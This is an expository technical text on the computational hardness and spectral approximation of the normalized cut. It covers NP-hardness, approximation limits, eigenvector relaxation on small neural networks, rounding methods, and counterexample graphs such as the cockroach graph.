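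The reduction starts from a version of PARTITION in which 2n numbers must be split into two sets of n with equal sums. The tree has a central vertex with 2n arms. Each arm has an inner vertex, which represents one of the numbers, and a very heavy outer vertex. With k = 3n + 1 groups, the best partition puts every outer vertex and n of the inner vertices in groups of their own, and merges the other n inner vertices with the central vertex. The mean is lowest when the merged numbers add up to half of the total, so finding the best partition again requires splitting the numbers into two sets with equal sums. Minimizing the largest of the k ratios instead of their mean is strongly NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-PARTITION.

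These results allow vertex weights that differ from the degrees, so they concern a more general problem than the n-cut. They also need k to grow with the tree. For a fixed k, Daneshgar and Javadi give a polynomial-time algorithm for a variant in which some vertices may stay outside all the groups. Its running time grows as the number of vertices raised to the power ⌊(3k − 3)/2⌋, which is 16 for twelve groups, so it is too slow for a large tree.

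The problem becomes hard even for two groups when the graph is slightly more complex than a tree. Daneshgar and Javadi prove that it is NP-complete for every fixed number of groups k ≥ 2 on weighted graphs of treewidth 2 (trees have treewidth 1). The tables used to solve minimum bisection on such graphs don't help here, because they list group sizes, and a group's total weight can take exponentially many values.

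### A one-sided variant that is easy

Small changes to the formula can also remove the difficulty. Hochbaum (2008), in *Polynomial time algorithms for bi-criteria, multi-objective and ratio problems*, considers a measure that some researchers in image segmentation also call the normalized cut:

W(S, V∖S) / W(S, S)

A variant of the normalized cut divides the weight leaving one group S by the weight inside it, counting each internal edge twice. It ignores the weight inside the other group. The researchers who proposed it for segmenting images believed that the time needed to minimize it grows exponentially with the size of the image, but Hochbaum shows how to minimize it in polynomial time.

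Hochbaum's method minimizes the ratio by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. Some group S has a ratio below a number λ exactly when W(S, V∖S) − λW(S, S) can be negative. Hochbaum checks this by finding a minimum cut between two fixed vertices in an auxiliary graph. Repeating the check with different values of λ narrows down the lowest ratio. The method also needs two seeds, an edge fixed in advance as part of the group and another as part of the background. Without them, the best choice would be to put the whole graph in S, with a ratio of 0.

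The same approach fails for the two-sided n-cut, where the question is whether W(X, Y) − λ vol(X) vol(Y)/vol(V) can be negative. The product of the volumes rewards separating each pair of vertices, as maximum cut does, and a minimum-cut algorithm cannot handle such rewards.

The one-sided measure can bring back the flaw in the minimum cut that the n-cut was meant to correct. In the toy network with two blocks and a stray input, if S is everything except input 5, the cut is 1 and the internal weight is 52, so the ratio is 0.019. If S is block Q with input 5, the ratio is 2/26, or 0.077. Minimizing the ratio therefore cuts off a single pixel rather than separating the blocks, unless the seeds rule this out.

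### How close an efficient algorithm can come

The proofs above do not rule out an efficient algorithm that always comes within 1 percent of the minimum n-cut. The best known guarantees are far weaker. They mostly concern conductance and the sparsest cut, which is the cut with the smallest ratio of weight to the product of the two group sizes. If volumes replace the sizes, multiplying this ratio by the constant vol(V) gives the n-cut for two groups.

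The algorithm by Arora, Rao and Vazirani approximates the sparsest cut within a factor of O(√log n), where n is the number of vertices, the same factor it gives for cuts with unequal sides. It places each vertex at a point in a high-dimensional space, keeping the squared distances between neighbours small compared with those between all pairs. The squared distances must obey the triangle inequality, so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. A partition is a special case with only two distinct points, so the best placement gives a lower bound on the objective value of every partition. Arora, Rao and Vazirani proved that if the points are well spread out, two large sets of them are at least about 1/√log n apart in squared distance. Cutting somewhere between these sets gives a partition within a factor of O(√log n) of the lower bound.

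For the n-cut on weighted graphs, Daneshgar and Javadi cite an algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of (4 + o(1)) log n of the minimum, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as the graph grows. For the perceptron's 1,818 vertices, the factor is about 30 if the logarithm is natural and the o(1) term is ignored. As with bisection, a random division would meet this guarantee unless the minimum is below about 0.033.

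Researchers have tried to prove that no efficient algorithm achieves any constant factor, but their proofs rely on two conjectures. The unique games conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002, concerns colouring the vertices of a graph where each edge has a rule by which the colour of either endpoint determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, we can find one easily by choosing a colour for one vertex, following the rules from there, and starting again with another colour if they conflict. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard when a few rules may fail. With enough colours, it should be NP-hard to distinguish a graph in which some colouring satisfies 99 percent of the rules from one in which no colouring satisfies more than 1 percent, and the same should hold for percentages closer to 100 and 0.

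Shuchi Chawla and colleagues proved, as did Khot and Nisheeth Vishnoi, that if the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the general sparsest cut problem within a constant factor unless P = NP. In the general problem, one can choose how much separating each pair of vertices counts. The conjecture has many other consequences of this type. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, if it is true, a large class of optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming does. Arora, Rao and Vazirani use semidefinite programming to place their points.

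For years it was unclear whether the conjecture was true. In 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker statement, a version of the 2-to-1 games conjecture, where a rule may leave two colours to choose from. They proved the variant in which a small share of the rules may fail (Windows on Theory, *Unique Games Conjecture*, 2018). According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), the result persuaded Boaz Barak, until then a prominent doubter, that there was very strong evidence for the full conjecture.

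OpenAI released a claimed proof of the full conjecture on 6 October 2026. Aaronson reports that it has a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had understood it by the following day. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI later withdrew three of the release's 722 manuscripts and patched 14 because of a sign error, and mathematicians had not fully confirmed the results by 23 October. Three weeks before the release, Shuo Wang and two colleagues had posted a weaker result by human mathematicians in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). It covers rules that leave up to four colours, in graphs where some colouring satisfies every rule.

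A proof of the unique games conjecture would not settle whether an efficient algorithm can approximate conductance or the n-cut within a constant factor. The known argument against constant factors requires choosing how much each pair of vertices counts, but the formulas for conductance and the n-cut fix those weights. For conductance, the argument relies instead on the small-set expansion conjecture, which Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed in 2010. They conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph that contains some small set with conductance close to 0 from a graph in which every set of that size has conductance close to 1. With Madhur Tulsiani, they showed that if this conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm approximates conductance within a constant factor, unless P = NP. The same applies to the n-cut for two groups, since the two measures differ by at most a factor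 of 2. Raghavendra and Steurer also proved that the small-set expansion conjecture implies the unique games conjecture, but a proof of the unique games conjecture would not by itself prove the small-set expansion conjecture.

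## Replacing the partition by eigenvectors: a network of six neurons

A network of six neurons is small enough that the relaxation and the rounding can be worked through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, arranged in two parallel pathways. Pathway A runs from input a1 through hidden neuron a2 to output a3, and pathway B runs from b1 through b2 to b3. Connections within a pathway have weight 1. Each input also connects to the other pathway's hidden neuron, and each hidden neuron to the other pathway's output, with weight 0.1.

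The inputs and outputs have degree 1.1 and the hidden neurons 2.2, so each channel has a volume of 4.4. Separating the channels cuts four connections with a total weight of 0.4, and the n-cut is 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 = 0.182. This is the optimum, because any other division into two groups cuts at least one connection of weight 1 and so has an n-cut of at least 0.45.

### The n-cut as a ratio

Give every neuron i a number y_i. Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two sums describe the vector y:

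- yᵀ(D − A)y = Σ A_ij (y_i − y_j)², with each edge counted once
- yᵀDy = Σ_i d_i y_i²

Gallier (2016), in *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs Applications to Graph Clustering*, compares the edges to springs, with heavier edges as stiffer springs. If y_i is the position of neuron i on a line, the first sum is the energy stored in the stretched springs, and the second measures how far the neurons spread out. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the Rayleigh quotient, which doesn't change if we multiply y by a nonzero constant.

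Now take a partition into X and Y. Set y_i = 1 for the neurons in X and y_i = −b for those in Y, where b = vol(X)/vol(Y). Edges inside a group contribute nothing to the first sum, and each cut edge contributes its weight times (1 + b)². The second sum is vol(X) + b² vol(Y), which equals (1 + b) vol(X). The quotient is then

(1 + b) W(X, Y) / vol(X) = W(X, Y)/vol(X) + W(X, Y)/vol(Y)

which is exactly the n-cut. In the six-neuron network the volumes are equal, so b = 1. The four cut edges contribute 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6, the second sum is 8.8, and the quotient is 0.182.

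This choice of b makes Σ d_i y_i equal to zero. Gallier proves that the quotient of a two-valued vector equals the n-cut only if this balance condition holds. If every partition used the values 1 and −1, the quotient would be 4 × cut/vol(V), and minimizing it would give the minimum cut. In the earlier toy network of nine neurons, this quotient would be lower for splitting off the stray input (0.074) than for separating the two blocks (0.148), although the n-cut is higher (1.019 versus 0.148).

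### Dropping the restriction to two values

Minimizing the quotient over two-valued vectors that satisfy the balance condition is still the n-cut problem, and still NP-hard. The relaxation keeps the balance condition but lets each y_i be any real number. At a minimum, a tiny change in any y_i leaves the quotient unchanged to first order. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

(D − A)y = λDy

where λ is the value of the quotient. Shi and Malik, who derived this equation for image segmentation, write W for the matrix A. It is a generalized eigenvalue problem, and standard software solves it quickly.

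A constant vector solves the equation with λ = 0, since all the differences y_i − y_j vanish, but it violates the balance condition. The best remaining solution belongs to the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ_2. It satisfies the balance condition automatically. Substituting z = D^(1/2)y turns the equation into an ordinary eigenvalue problem for the normalized Laplacian,

L = D^(−1/2)(D − A)D^(−1/2)

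This matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to one another. The vector z is perpendicular to the first eigenvector exactly when Σ d_i y_i = 0. Filan and colleagues instead use the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), which has the same eigenvalues but has y as an eigenvector in place of z. Von Luxburg recommends this matrix because the entries of z also depend on the neurons' degrees. In the six-neuron network, neurons of the same channel would have different entries in z only because hidden neurons have twice the degree of the others.

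Every partition corresponds to a vector that the relaxed problem allows, so no two-way n-cut can be lower than λ_2.

### When the relaxation is exact

For a single neuron, the eigenvalue equation reads

(1 − λ) y_i = Σ_j A_ij y_j / d_i

The right-hand side is the average of the neighbours' values, weighted by the connections. One candidate solution is y = 1 on channel A and −1 on channel B. Input a1 has neighbours a2 and b2, and their weighted average is (1 − 0.1)/1.1 = 0.818. For hidden neuron a2, the average is (2 − 0.2)/2.2 = 0.818, and output a3 has the same average as a1. For each neuron in channel B, it is −0.818. Each average is therefore 0.818 times the neuron's own value, so the vector solves the equation with λ = 1 − 0.818 = 0.182.

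The six eigenvalues are 0, 0.182, 1, 1, 1.818 and 2. The second smallest, 0.182, is the relaxed value. It equals the optimal n-cut, and its eigenvector gives the best partition exactly.

This works because every neuron sends the same share of its weight, one eleventh, to the other channel. Meila (2015) gives the general condition in a lemma in *Spectral Clustering*. The matrix has k eigenvectors that are constant on each of k groups if neurons in the same group all send the same share of their weight to any given group, apart from a degenerate case that the lemma excludes. If these eigenvectors also belong to the k smallest eigenvalues, the partition has the lowest possible n-cut and spectral clustering finds it.

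Both requirements are necessary. Dividing the six neurons into the two hidden ones and the other four also gives equal shares, because every neuron sends all its weight to the opposite group. The vector with 1 on the hidden neurons and −1 on the others is an eigenvector, but its eigenvalue is 2, the largest possible. This is also the division's n-cut, the worst possible. Any network with connections only between adjacent layers has such an eigenvector, which separates the odd layers from the even ones.

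The relaxation can be exact even when the connections between groups are strong. Meila illustrates this with 30 points in three groups, where a random walker stays in its group at each step with probability 0.67 in one group and 0.5 in the other two. The n-cut is 1.33, compared with 2 for a random division into three, yet the eigenvectors separate the groups almost perfectly even after Meila adds noise.

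### Uneven cross-connections

Suppose we move all the weight between the channels to the first layer. The connections a1–b2 and b1–a2 now have weight 0.2, and those from the hidden neurons to the opposite outputs have weight 0. Each channel still has a volume of 4.4 and the cut is still 0.4, so separating the channels gives the same normalized cut of 0.182. Every other division still gives at least 0.45.

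An input neuron now has a sixth of its connection weight going to the other channel, a hidden neuron has an eleventh, and an output neuron has none. If the neurons in a1's channel have the value 1 and those in the other channel have −1, the weighted averages over the neighbours of a1, a2 and a3 are 0.667, 0.818 and 1. An eigenvector would need these averages to equal the same factor, 1 − λ, so the two-valued vector cannot be an eigenvector.

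The actual second eigenvector, scaled so that a2 has the value 1, is

- 0.80, 1.00 and 1.20 for a1, a2 and a3
- −0.80, −1.00 and −1.20 for b1, b2 and b3

Its eigenvalue is 1 − √(23/33) = 0.165. In terms of springs, the inputs have moved toward the other channel, which relaxes the two cross-connections and lowers their energy from 1.60 to 1.29. The connections within the channels stretch a little and add 0.16. The spread remains 8.8, so the quotient drops from 0.182 to 0.165.

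No partition can achieve this reduction, because each input must belong entirely to one channel. The relaxed value is 0.017 below the optimal n-cut, and this difference is the relaxation gap.

### More than two groups

For k groups, one vector is not enough, and each group X_j gets its own vector h_j. Its entries are 1/√vol(X_j) for the neurons in the group and 0 for all others. Then h_jᵀ(D − A)h_j equals W(X_j, V∖X_j)/vol(X_j), the group's term in the n-cut. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix H,

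n-cut = trace(Hᵀ(D − A)H), where HᵀDH = I

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix. The vectors t_j = D^(1/2)h_j have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The n-cut is the sum of the k numbers t_jᵀLt_j. The relaxation allows any k perpendicular vectors of length 1.

A short argument gives the minimum. Let u_1, …, u_n be perpendicular eigenvectors of L with length 1 and eigenvalues λ_1 ≤ … ≤ λ_n. Writing each t_j as a combination of them gives

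Σ_j t_jᵀLt_j = Σ_i p_i λ_i, where p_i = Σ_j (u_iᵀt_j)²

The weights p_i add up to k, because each of the k vectors t_j has length 1. No weight exceeds 1, because p_i is the squared length of the projection of u_i onto the space that the t_j span. With a total weight of k to distribute and at most 1 for each eigenvalue, the lowest sum comes from putting a weight of 1 on each of the k smallest. Therefore

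n-cut(X_1, …, X_k) ≥ λ_1 + … + λ_k

for every partition into k groups. Meila calls this the Multicut Lemma. Gallier reaches the same inequality through the Poincaré separation theorem, which compares the eigenvalues of the k × k matrix TᵀLT with those of L one by one, where T has the t_j as its columns. For k = 2 the bound is just λ_2, since λ_1 is always 0.

The relaxation can be exact for one value of k and not for the next. With equal cross-weights, the six-neuron network has a relaxed value of 0 + 0.182 + 1 = 1.182 for three groups. The best partition keeps one channel whole and splits an input or an output off the other channel, for a value of 0.091 + 0.394 + 1 = 1.485. The relaxation gap is therefore 0.303 for three groups, whereas it was zero for two.

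### From eigenvectors back to groups

With two groups, the simplest rounding rule puts neurons with positive entries in one group and the rest in the other. It recovers the channels in both versions of the six-neuron network. A sweep cut is more careful. It sorts the neurons by their entries, tries every split of the sorted list and keeps the one with the lowest n-cut. A graph with n neurons has only n − 1 such splits. For the uneven network they are:

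| Neurons above the threshold | N-cut |
|---|---|
| a3 | 1.128 |
| a3, a2 | 0.589 |
| a3, a2, a1 | 0.182 |
| a3, a2, a1, b1 | 0.589 |
| a3, a2, a1, b1, b2 | 1.128 |

A full sweep includes the split at zero, so it never does worse than rounding by sign. Shi and Malik tried a limited number of evenly spaced thresholds, which worked well because the entries in their image experiments formed clearly separated clumps. They also mention splitting at the median, which gives the two groups equal numbers of vertices.

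For every graph, Cheeger's inequality gives an upper bound, in terms of λ_2, on the conductance of the sweep cut, which is the best threshold cut. It does not cover a split at zero or at the median. Even the best threshold cut can be far from optimal on some graphs.

For more groups, the usual rule is k-means. Neuron i becomes a point whose k coordinates are its entries in the first k eigenvectors. If the relaxation is exact, all neurons in a group share the same point. Otherwise they form clumps that may be tight or blurred. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. No round increases the sum of squared distances between points and their centres, so the algorithm always stops, but it can stop at a local optimum.

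For example, take three channels of three neurons, A, B and C, with weights of 1 inside each channel and a connection of 0.01 from every input to the hidden neurons of the other two channels. Separating the channels gives an n-cut of 0.030. The neurons form three tight clumps at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Suppose one centre starts midway between clumps A and B, and the other two start inside clump C, one near its output c3 and the other near c1 and c2. Every point is closest to the centre of its own group, so nothing moves. The algorithm merges A and B into one group and splits C into two, with an n-cut of 1.347.

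Running k-means from several random starts makes this less likely. Filan and colleagues used this procedure on neural networks, with twelve eigenvectors and twelve groups. They used the software's default of ten starts for most networks and 100 for large image classifiers, whose clusterings were less stable. The software keeps the run with the smallest sum of squared distances, which is not necessarily the one with the lowest n-cut.

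Von Luxburg writes that there is "nothing principled" about using k-means here, since any clustering method would succeed on clearly separated clumps. *Fast and Simple Spectral Clustering in Theory and Practice* (Macgregor, 2023) notes that minimizing the sum of squared distances is itself NP-hard, so the relaxation has replaced one hard problem with an easy one followed by another hard one. k-means++, a common way of spreading out the starting centres, guarantees a sum of squared distances within a factor of O(log n) of the minimum, but this guarantee does not cover the n-cut. *Partitioning Well-Clustered Graphs* (2014) connects the two by assuming that the graph has pronounced clusters, and *A Tighter Analysis of Spectral Clustering, and Beyond* (Macgregor and Sun, 2022) weakens that assumption.

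An alternative is to split the graph in two with a sweep cut and then split the parts again. Shi and Malik preferred to compute a new eigenvector for each part, because they found the higher eigenvectors of the whole graph unreliable. Meila recommends k-means on k eigenvectors for up to about ten groups and repeated splitting beyond that, so the twelve groups Filan and colleagues use are slightly above that range. Macgregor and Sun found that using fewer than k eigenvectors gives better groups on many practical graphs, though the lower bound still needs all k eigenvalues.

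### The cost of a few eigenvectors

Computing all the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ steps, or 6 billion for the perceptron with 1,818 neurons. Clustering needs only the first few eigenvectors, which the Lanczos method approximates by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each product takes about two multiplications per edge, because missing edges contribute nothing. For the perceptron, each product takes about 800,000 multiplications before pruning and 80,000 after pruning has removed 90 percent of the weights.

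In their image experiments, Shi and Malik typically needed fewer than √n products. If the same held for the perceptron, 43 products would be enough, or about 34 million multiplications before pruning. Von Luxburg explains that the method converges faster when the eigengap, the distance between λ_k and λ_(k+1), is large, so a network without distinct groups may take longer. Filan and colleagues used the ARPACK library, which relies on a method of the same family.

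Computing the eigenvectors takes most of the running time of spectral clustering, and Macgregor proposes to skip this step. His algorithm starts with a few random vectors and repeatedly multiplies each by I − L/2. Each multiplication scales the part of the vector along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − λ/2, so after enough rounds mainly the parts with small eigenvalues remain. Halving L is essential for layered networks because they have an eigenvalue of 2. Multiplying by I − L would scale the corresponding part of the vector by −1, so it would never shrink.

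Macgregor suggests log k vectors and 10 log(n/k) rounds. With natural logarithms, dividing the perceptron into twelve groups would take about 3 vectors and 50 rounds, or 150 products. The time to compute the vectors is nearly proportional to the number of edges. His proof that the algorithm finds the right groups assumes that the graph divides into exactly k groups of low conductance. Filan and colleagues found n-cuts above 10 for untrained perceptrons with twelve groups, so these networks show no sign of such a structure.

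### Relaxation gap and rounding loss

The relaxation gap depends only on the graph and the number of groups. The rounding loss also depends on the rounding rule and, for k-means, on the random start. The small networks show how the two can vary separately:

| Network and rounding | Relaxed value | Optimal n-cut | N-cut found | Relaxation gap | Rounding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, equal cross-weights, sweep cut | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
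| Two channels, uneven cross-weights, sweep cut | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Two channels, uneven cross-weights, threshold at 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.589 | 0.017 | 0.407 |
| Three channels, k-means with a bad start | 0.029 | 0.030 | 1.347 | 0.0002 | 1.317 |

More random starts or a better threshold can reduce the rounding loss, but they cannot change the relaxation gap. Narrowing that gap requires a different relaxation with a higher lower bound.

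The gap and the loss add up to the difference between the n-cut found and the relaxed value. Meila chooses the number of groups, k, by looking for a difference near zero and a large eigengap. For the six neurons with equal cross-weights, the difference at k = 2 is zero and the eigengap is 1 − 0.182 = 0.818. At k = 3, the difference is at least 0.303 and the eigengap is zero, because the third and fourth eigenvalues are both 1. The software may then return any combination of the two corresponding eigenvectors, and which channel k-means splits can depend on the combination returned.

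## The cockroach graph and other graphs that defeat the eigenvector cut

In both six-neuron networks, splitting the second eigenvector at zero gives the best partition. On some other graphs, the same rule gives a partition with a much higher cut value than the best one, and the ratio between the two values grows with the size of the graph. *On the Quality of Spectral Separators* (Guattery and Miller, 1998) gives the best-known examples.

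The simplest of these graphs is the cockroach graph, a ladder with rungs along only half its length. It has two parallel paths of 2r vertices each, joined by r rungs in the half that forms the body. The rest of each path is an antenna with r vertices. Every edge has weight 1, and the graph has n = 4r vertices.

Separating both antennas from the body divides the graph into equal halves and cuts 2 edges, however long the graph is. Spectral bisection instead separates one path from the other, which also gives equal halves but cuts all r rungs. That is r/2, or n/8, times as many edges as necessary.

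### Why the eigenvector separates the two paths

Guattery and Miller's result concerns the unnormalized Laplacian, D − A. Its second eigenvector minimizes Σ A_ij (y_i − y_j)² / Σ y_i² among vectors whose entries sum to zero. The denominator counts every vertex equally, whatever its degree. This minimization relaxes the ratio cut, which divides the weight leaving each group by the number of vertices in the group instead of its volume.

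Swapping the two paths leaves the graph unchanged, and this symmetry restricts the eigenvectors. Perera and Mizoguchi (2018), in *Bipartition of graphs based on the normalized cut and spectral methods*, give the argument for the normalized Laplacian, and it also works for D − A. If y is an eigenvector, so is its swapped copy, with the same eigenvalue. When that eigenvalue occurs only once, the copy must be a multiple cy. Swapping twice restores y, so c² = 1. Therefore, either every vertex has the same entry as its partner on the other path (c = 1), or every vertex has the negative of its partner's entry (c = −1).

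That leaves two candidates for the second eigenvector:

- The lengthwise vector has equal entries on the two paths. It falls from positive values at the tips of the antennas to negative values at the far end of the body. The rungs don't stretch at all, so its eigenvalue is that of a single path with 2r vertices, 4 sin²(π/4r).
- The crosswise vector has opposite entries on the two paths. It stays close to zero on the body, where rungs would otherwise stretch, and has its largest entries at the tips.

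Both vectors make about a quarter of a wave along each antenna. The lengthwise vector reaches zero exactly where the body begins. The crosswise vector is still slightly above zero there and decays inside the body, so its wave is a little longer and its eigenvalue is a little lower.

With r = 10, the graph has 40 vertices. The crosswise eigenvalue is 0.0209 and the lengthwise one is 0.0246, so the crosswise vector has the second-smallest eigenvalue. On one path, its entries fall from 1 at the tip of the antenna to 0.197 at the base and 0.053 at the first rung. They then shrink by a factor of almost four at each rung, to about 0.0000005 at the last. The other path has the same entries with a minus sign. Splitting at zero therefore separates the paths and cuts all ten rungs. Splitting at the median does the same, since half of the entries are positive.

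The sign rule cannot produce the bisection that cuts the fewest edges, which separates the two antennas from the body. According to a theorem by Miroslav Fiedler, the vertices with positive or zero entries in the second eigenvector of D − A always form a connected piece, and so do those with negative or zero entries. The two antennas are connected only through the body, so they cannot make up one side of the cut by themselves.

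### Cutting off one antenna

A sweep cut along the same eigenvector avoids the mistake. The ten highest entries belong to one antenna, so one threshold separates that antenna from the rest of the graph by cutting a single edge.

| Division (r = 10) | Edges cut | Vertices | Ratio cut | N-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path / the other | 10 | 20 and 20 | 1.000 | 0.417 |
| Both antennas / body | 2 | 20 and 20 | 0.200 | 0.087 |
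| One antenna / the rest | 1 | 10 and 30 | 0.133 | 0.066 |

Von Luxburg calls the separation of both antennas from the body the ideal ratio cut, but cutting off one antenna gives a lower value, 4/(3r) instead of 2/r for general r. The sign rule's value is therefore 3r/4 times the true optimum, which the sweep cut finds. Splitting at zero and splitting at the median fail on this graph only because they ignore how large the eigenvector's entries are.

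The cockroach graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing edges, and no vertex has more than three edges. Spielman and Teng (2007) proved that spectral partitioning finds good partitions of all planar graphs with bounded degree, but they also warn that naive versions such as spectral bisection "will fail miserably" on some graphs. Both statements hold for the cockroach graph because they concern different rules for rounding the eigenvector to a partition. In *Reweighted Spectral Partitioning Works*, Spalding-Jamieson (2025) gives near-optimal guarantees for cuts that remove vertices instead of edges in many classes of graphs, using a method that changes the weights first.

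### The normalized version

Studies of neural networks use the normalized Laplacian, and whether the sign rule fails with it depends on the length of the antennas. The denominator of the Rayleigh quotient is now Σ d_i y_i², which gives most body vertices a weight of three and most antenna vertices a weight of two. The extra weight on the body lowers the quotient of the lengthwise vector, which has large entries on the body, but hardly affects that of the crosswise vector, whose entries there are close to zero.

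When the antennas have as many vertices as the body has rungs, the crosswise vector is the second eigenvector only up to r = 8. From r = 9 on, the lengthwise vector has the lower eigenvalue. For r = 10, splitting the lengthwise vector at zero puts both antennas and the first rung on one side, with an n-cut of 0.084, much better than 0.417 but still above the optimum of 0.066. The sweep cut can't reach the optimum because the two antennas have identical entries, so no threshold separates them. The lowest n-cut it finds is about 0.083.

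In large graphs, the eigenvector cut fails again when the antennas are more than √1.5 (about 1.22) times as long as the body, because the crosswise vector is then the second eigenvector. Perera and Mizoguchi derive the minimum n-cut for antennas and bodies of any length. Except in very small graphs, cutting off one antenna is optimal when the antenna is longer than about 0.62 times the length of the body. For shorter antennas, the best cut severs two edges at a point that gives the two sides nearly equal volumes.

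With ten rungs and antennas of 20 vertices, the three costs are

- relaxed value: 0.003
- optimal n-cut: 0.036
- n-cut found: 0.294 by sign, 0.036 by sweep cut

The sweep cut has no rounding loss, but the relaxation gap is still large in relative terms, because the eigenvector can change gradually along a whole antenna while a partition must change all at once across one edge.

### Trees joined along a path

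Guattery and Miller also built graphs on which every threshold is bad. They start with a double tree, which is two complete binary trees with an edge between their roots. They line up q copies of a double tree with p vertices and join each vertex to its counterpart in the next copy, which gives a graph with n = pq vertices.

This graph can be halved in two natural ways. Cutting the line of copies in the middle severs p edges, one for each vertex of the double tree. Cutting every copy between its two roots severs q edges, which is better when q is smaller than p.

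For a graph built in this way, each eigenvalue of D − A is the sum of an eigenvalue of the double tree and an eigenvalue of a path with q vertices. Zero is an eigenvalue of both, so the second-smallest eigenvalue of the whole is the smaller of the two second eigenvalues. For large graphs, these are approximately

- double tree: 4/(3p)
- path: π²/q²

If q is larger than about 2.7√p, the path has the smaller second eigenvalue. The second eigenvector then changes only from copy to copy, and all p vertices within a copy have the same entry. Any threshold between two different entries therefore separates whole copies from each other and cuts p edges. The eigenvector doesn't contain the information needed to find the better cut, so no rounding rule can recover it.

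With q just above that limit, n is about 2.7 p^1.5, and the ratio p/q grows in proportion to n^(1/3). For example, two trees of 1,023 vertices each give p = 2,046, and 124 copies are enough, so the graph has 253,704 vertices. The best threshold cuts 2,046 edges when 124 would be enough, a factor of 16.5. This factor grows more slowly than the cockroach graph's n/8, which would be over 30,000 at the same size, but the sweep cut cannot avoid it.

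Using a few more eigenvectors does not help. The path's eigenvalues are approximately (π/q)², (2π/q)², (3π/q)² and so on, so if the path is three times as long, three eigenvectors that do not divide the tree come before the first one that does. With this longer path, the factor drops from 16.5 to 5.5, but it still grows with the size of the trees. Guattery and Miller proved that for any fixed number of eigenvectors, there are graphs on which an algorithm that uses them all does no better than one that uses only the second.

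The calculation uses the unnormalized Laplacian, D − A. It would carry over to the normalized Laplacian if every vertex had the same degree. Adding loops (edges from a vertex to itself) can equalize the degrees, and von Luxburg notes that loops leave D − A unchanged. If loops raise every degree to 5, the normalized Laplacian is D − A divided by 5, so it has the same eigenvectors. But the weight graph of a layered network has no loops.

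### An error of order n squared

The cockroach graph is sparse, so even the worst bisection cuts few edges in absolute terms. *On the Maximal Error of Spectral Approximation of Graph Bisection* (Urschel and Zikatanov, 2015) uses a dense graph to make the absolute error as large as possible. The graph has four groups of m vertices, and each group is connected internally. Each vertex in group 1 has one edge to a counterpart in group 2, and groups 3 and 4 are linked in the same way. Every vertex in group 2 is connected to every vertex in group 3.

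With m = 64 there are 256 vertices, and the second eigenvector of D − A has the entries 1, 0.008, −0.008 and −1 on the four groups. The entries of the two middle groups are so close that the 4,096 edges between them add little to the sum of squared differences that the eigenvector minimizes, but splitting at zero or at the median cuts all of these edges. Putting groups 1 and 4 on one side and groups 2 and 3 on the other cuts only 128 edges. By Fiedler's theorem, the sign rule can't produce this division because no edges join groups 1 and 4.

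In general, spectral bisection cuts n²/16 edges when n/2 would be enough. Urschel and Zikatanov conclude that for n above 48 the largest error exceeds n²/384. The subtraction in their proof, n²/16 − n²/24, gives the stronger bound n²/48. The error cannot grow faster than n², because a graph has fewer than n²/2 edges.

The ratio of n²/16 to n/2 is n/8, the same as for the cockroach graph. The sweep cut again avoids this problem, because one of its thresholds separates group 1 from the rest of the graph by cutting 64 edges, although this is not a bisection.

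### How much a trained network resembles these graphs

A cockroach graph can be the weight graph of a layered network. If vertex j of the first path is in layer j and vertex j of the second path is in layer j + 1, every edge joins adjacent layers. The 40-vertex example then has 21 layers with at most two neurons each. Image classifiers usually have fewer, wider layers. The standard perceptron of Filan and colleagues has six, with hundreds of neurons in all but the last.

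The sign rule's failure also depends on exact symmetry, which trained weights never have. Each entry on the body is the sum of a part that the two paths share and a part with opposite signs on the two paths. The opposite part shrinks by a factor of almost four at each rung, while the shared part does not shrink. If the antennas differ even slightly, the shared part is nonzero, and far enough along the body it exceeds the opposite part, so both paths have the same sign there. With a shared part of about 0.001, the sign rule cuts only the first four or so rungs, however many the graph has.

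Urschel and Zikatanov's graph is dense in the middle, like two fully connected layers, but it cannot be the weight graph of a layered network. Any edge inside group 2 forms a triangle with each vertex of group 3, and a graph with edges only between adjacent layers has no triangles. The construction no longer works without the edges inside the groups, because other eigenvectors then have a smaller eigenvalue than the one that separates the groups. For m = 64, the two eigenvalues are 0.984 and 0.992.

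A dense layered network can still reproduce the effect. Suppose a network has eight layers of 256 neurons, with adjacent layers fully connected by weights of 1 except at two bottlenecks. Between layers 2 and 3, and between layers 6 and 7, neurons are connected one-to-one. This gives three modules: layers 1–2, layers 3–6 and layers 7–8. The second eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian is close to 1 on the first module and −1 on the last, and its entries on the middle module lie between about −0.006 and 0.006. The sign rule cuts the middle module in half, with an n-cut of 0.40, while a sweep cut finds a bottleneck with an n-cut of 0.0024.

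Again, the sign rule fails only when the two ends are almost perfectly balanced. If the connections at one bottleneck are 10 percent heavier, all entries on the middle module shift by about 0.05 and so have the same sign, and the sign rule cuts at a bottleneck too. The median rule still cuts the middle module in half because it always puts equal numbers of neurons on each side.

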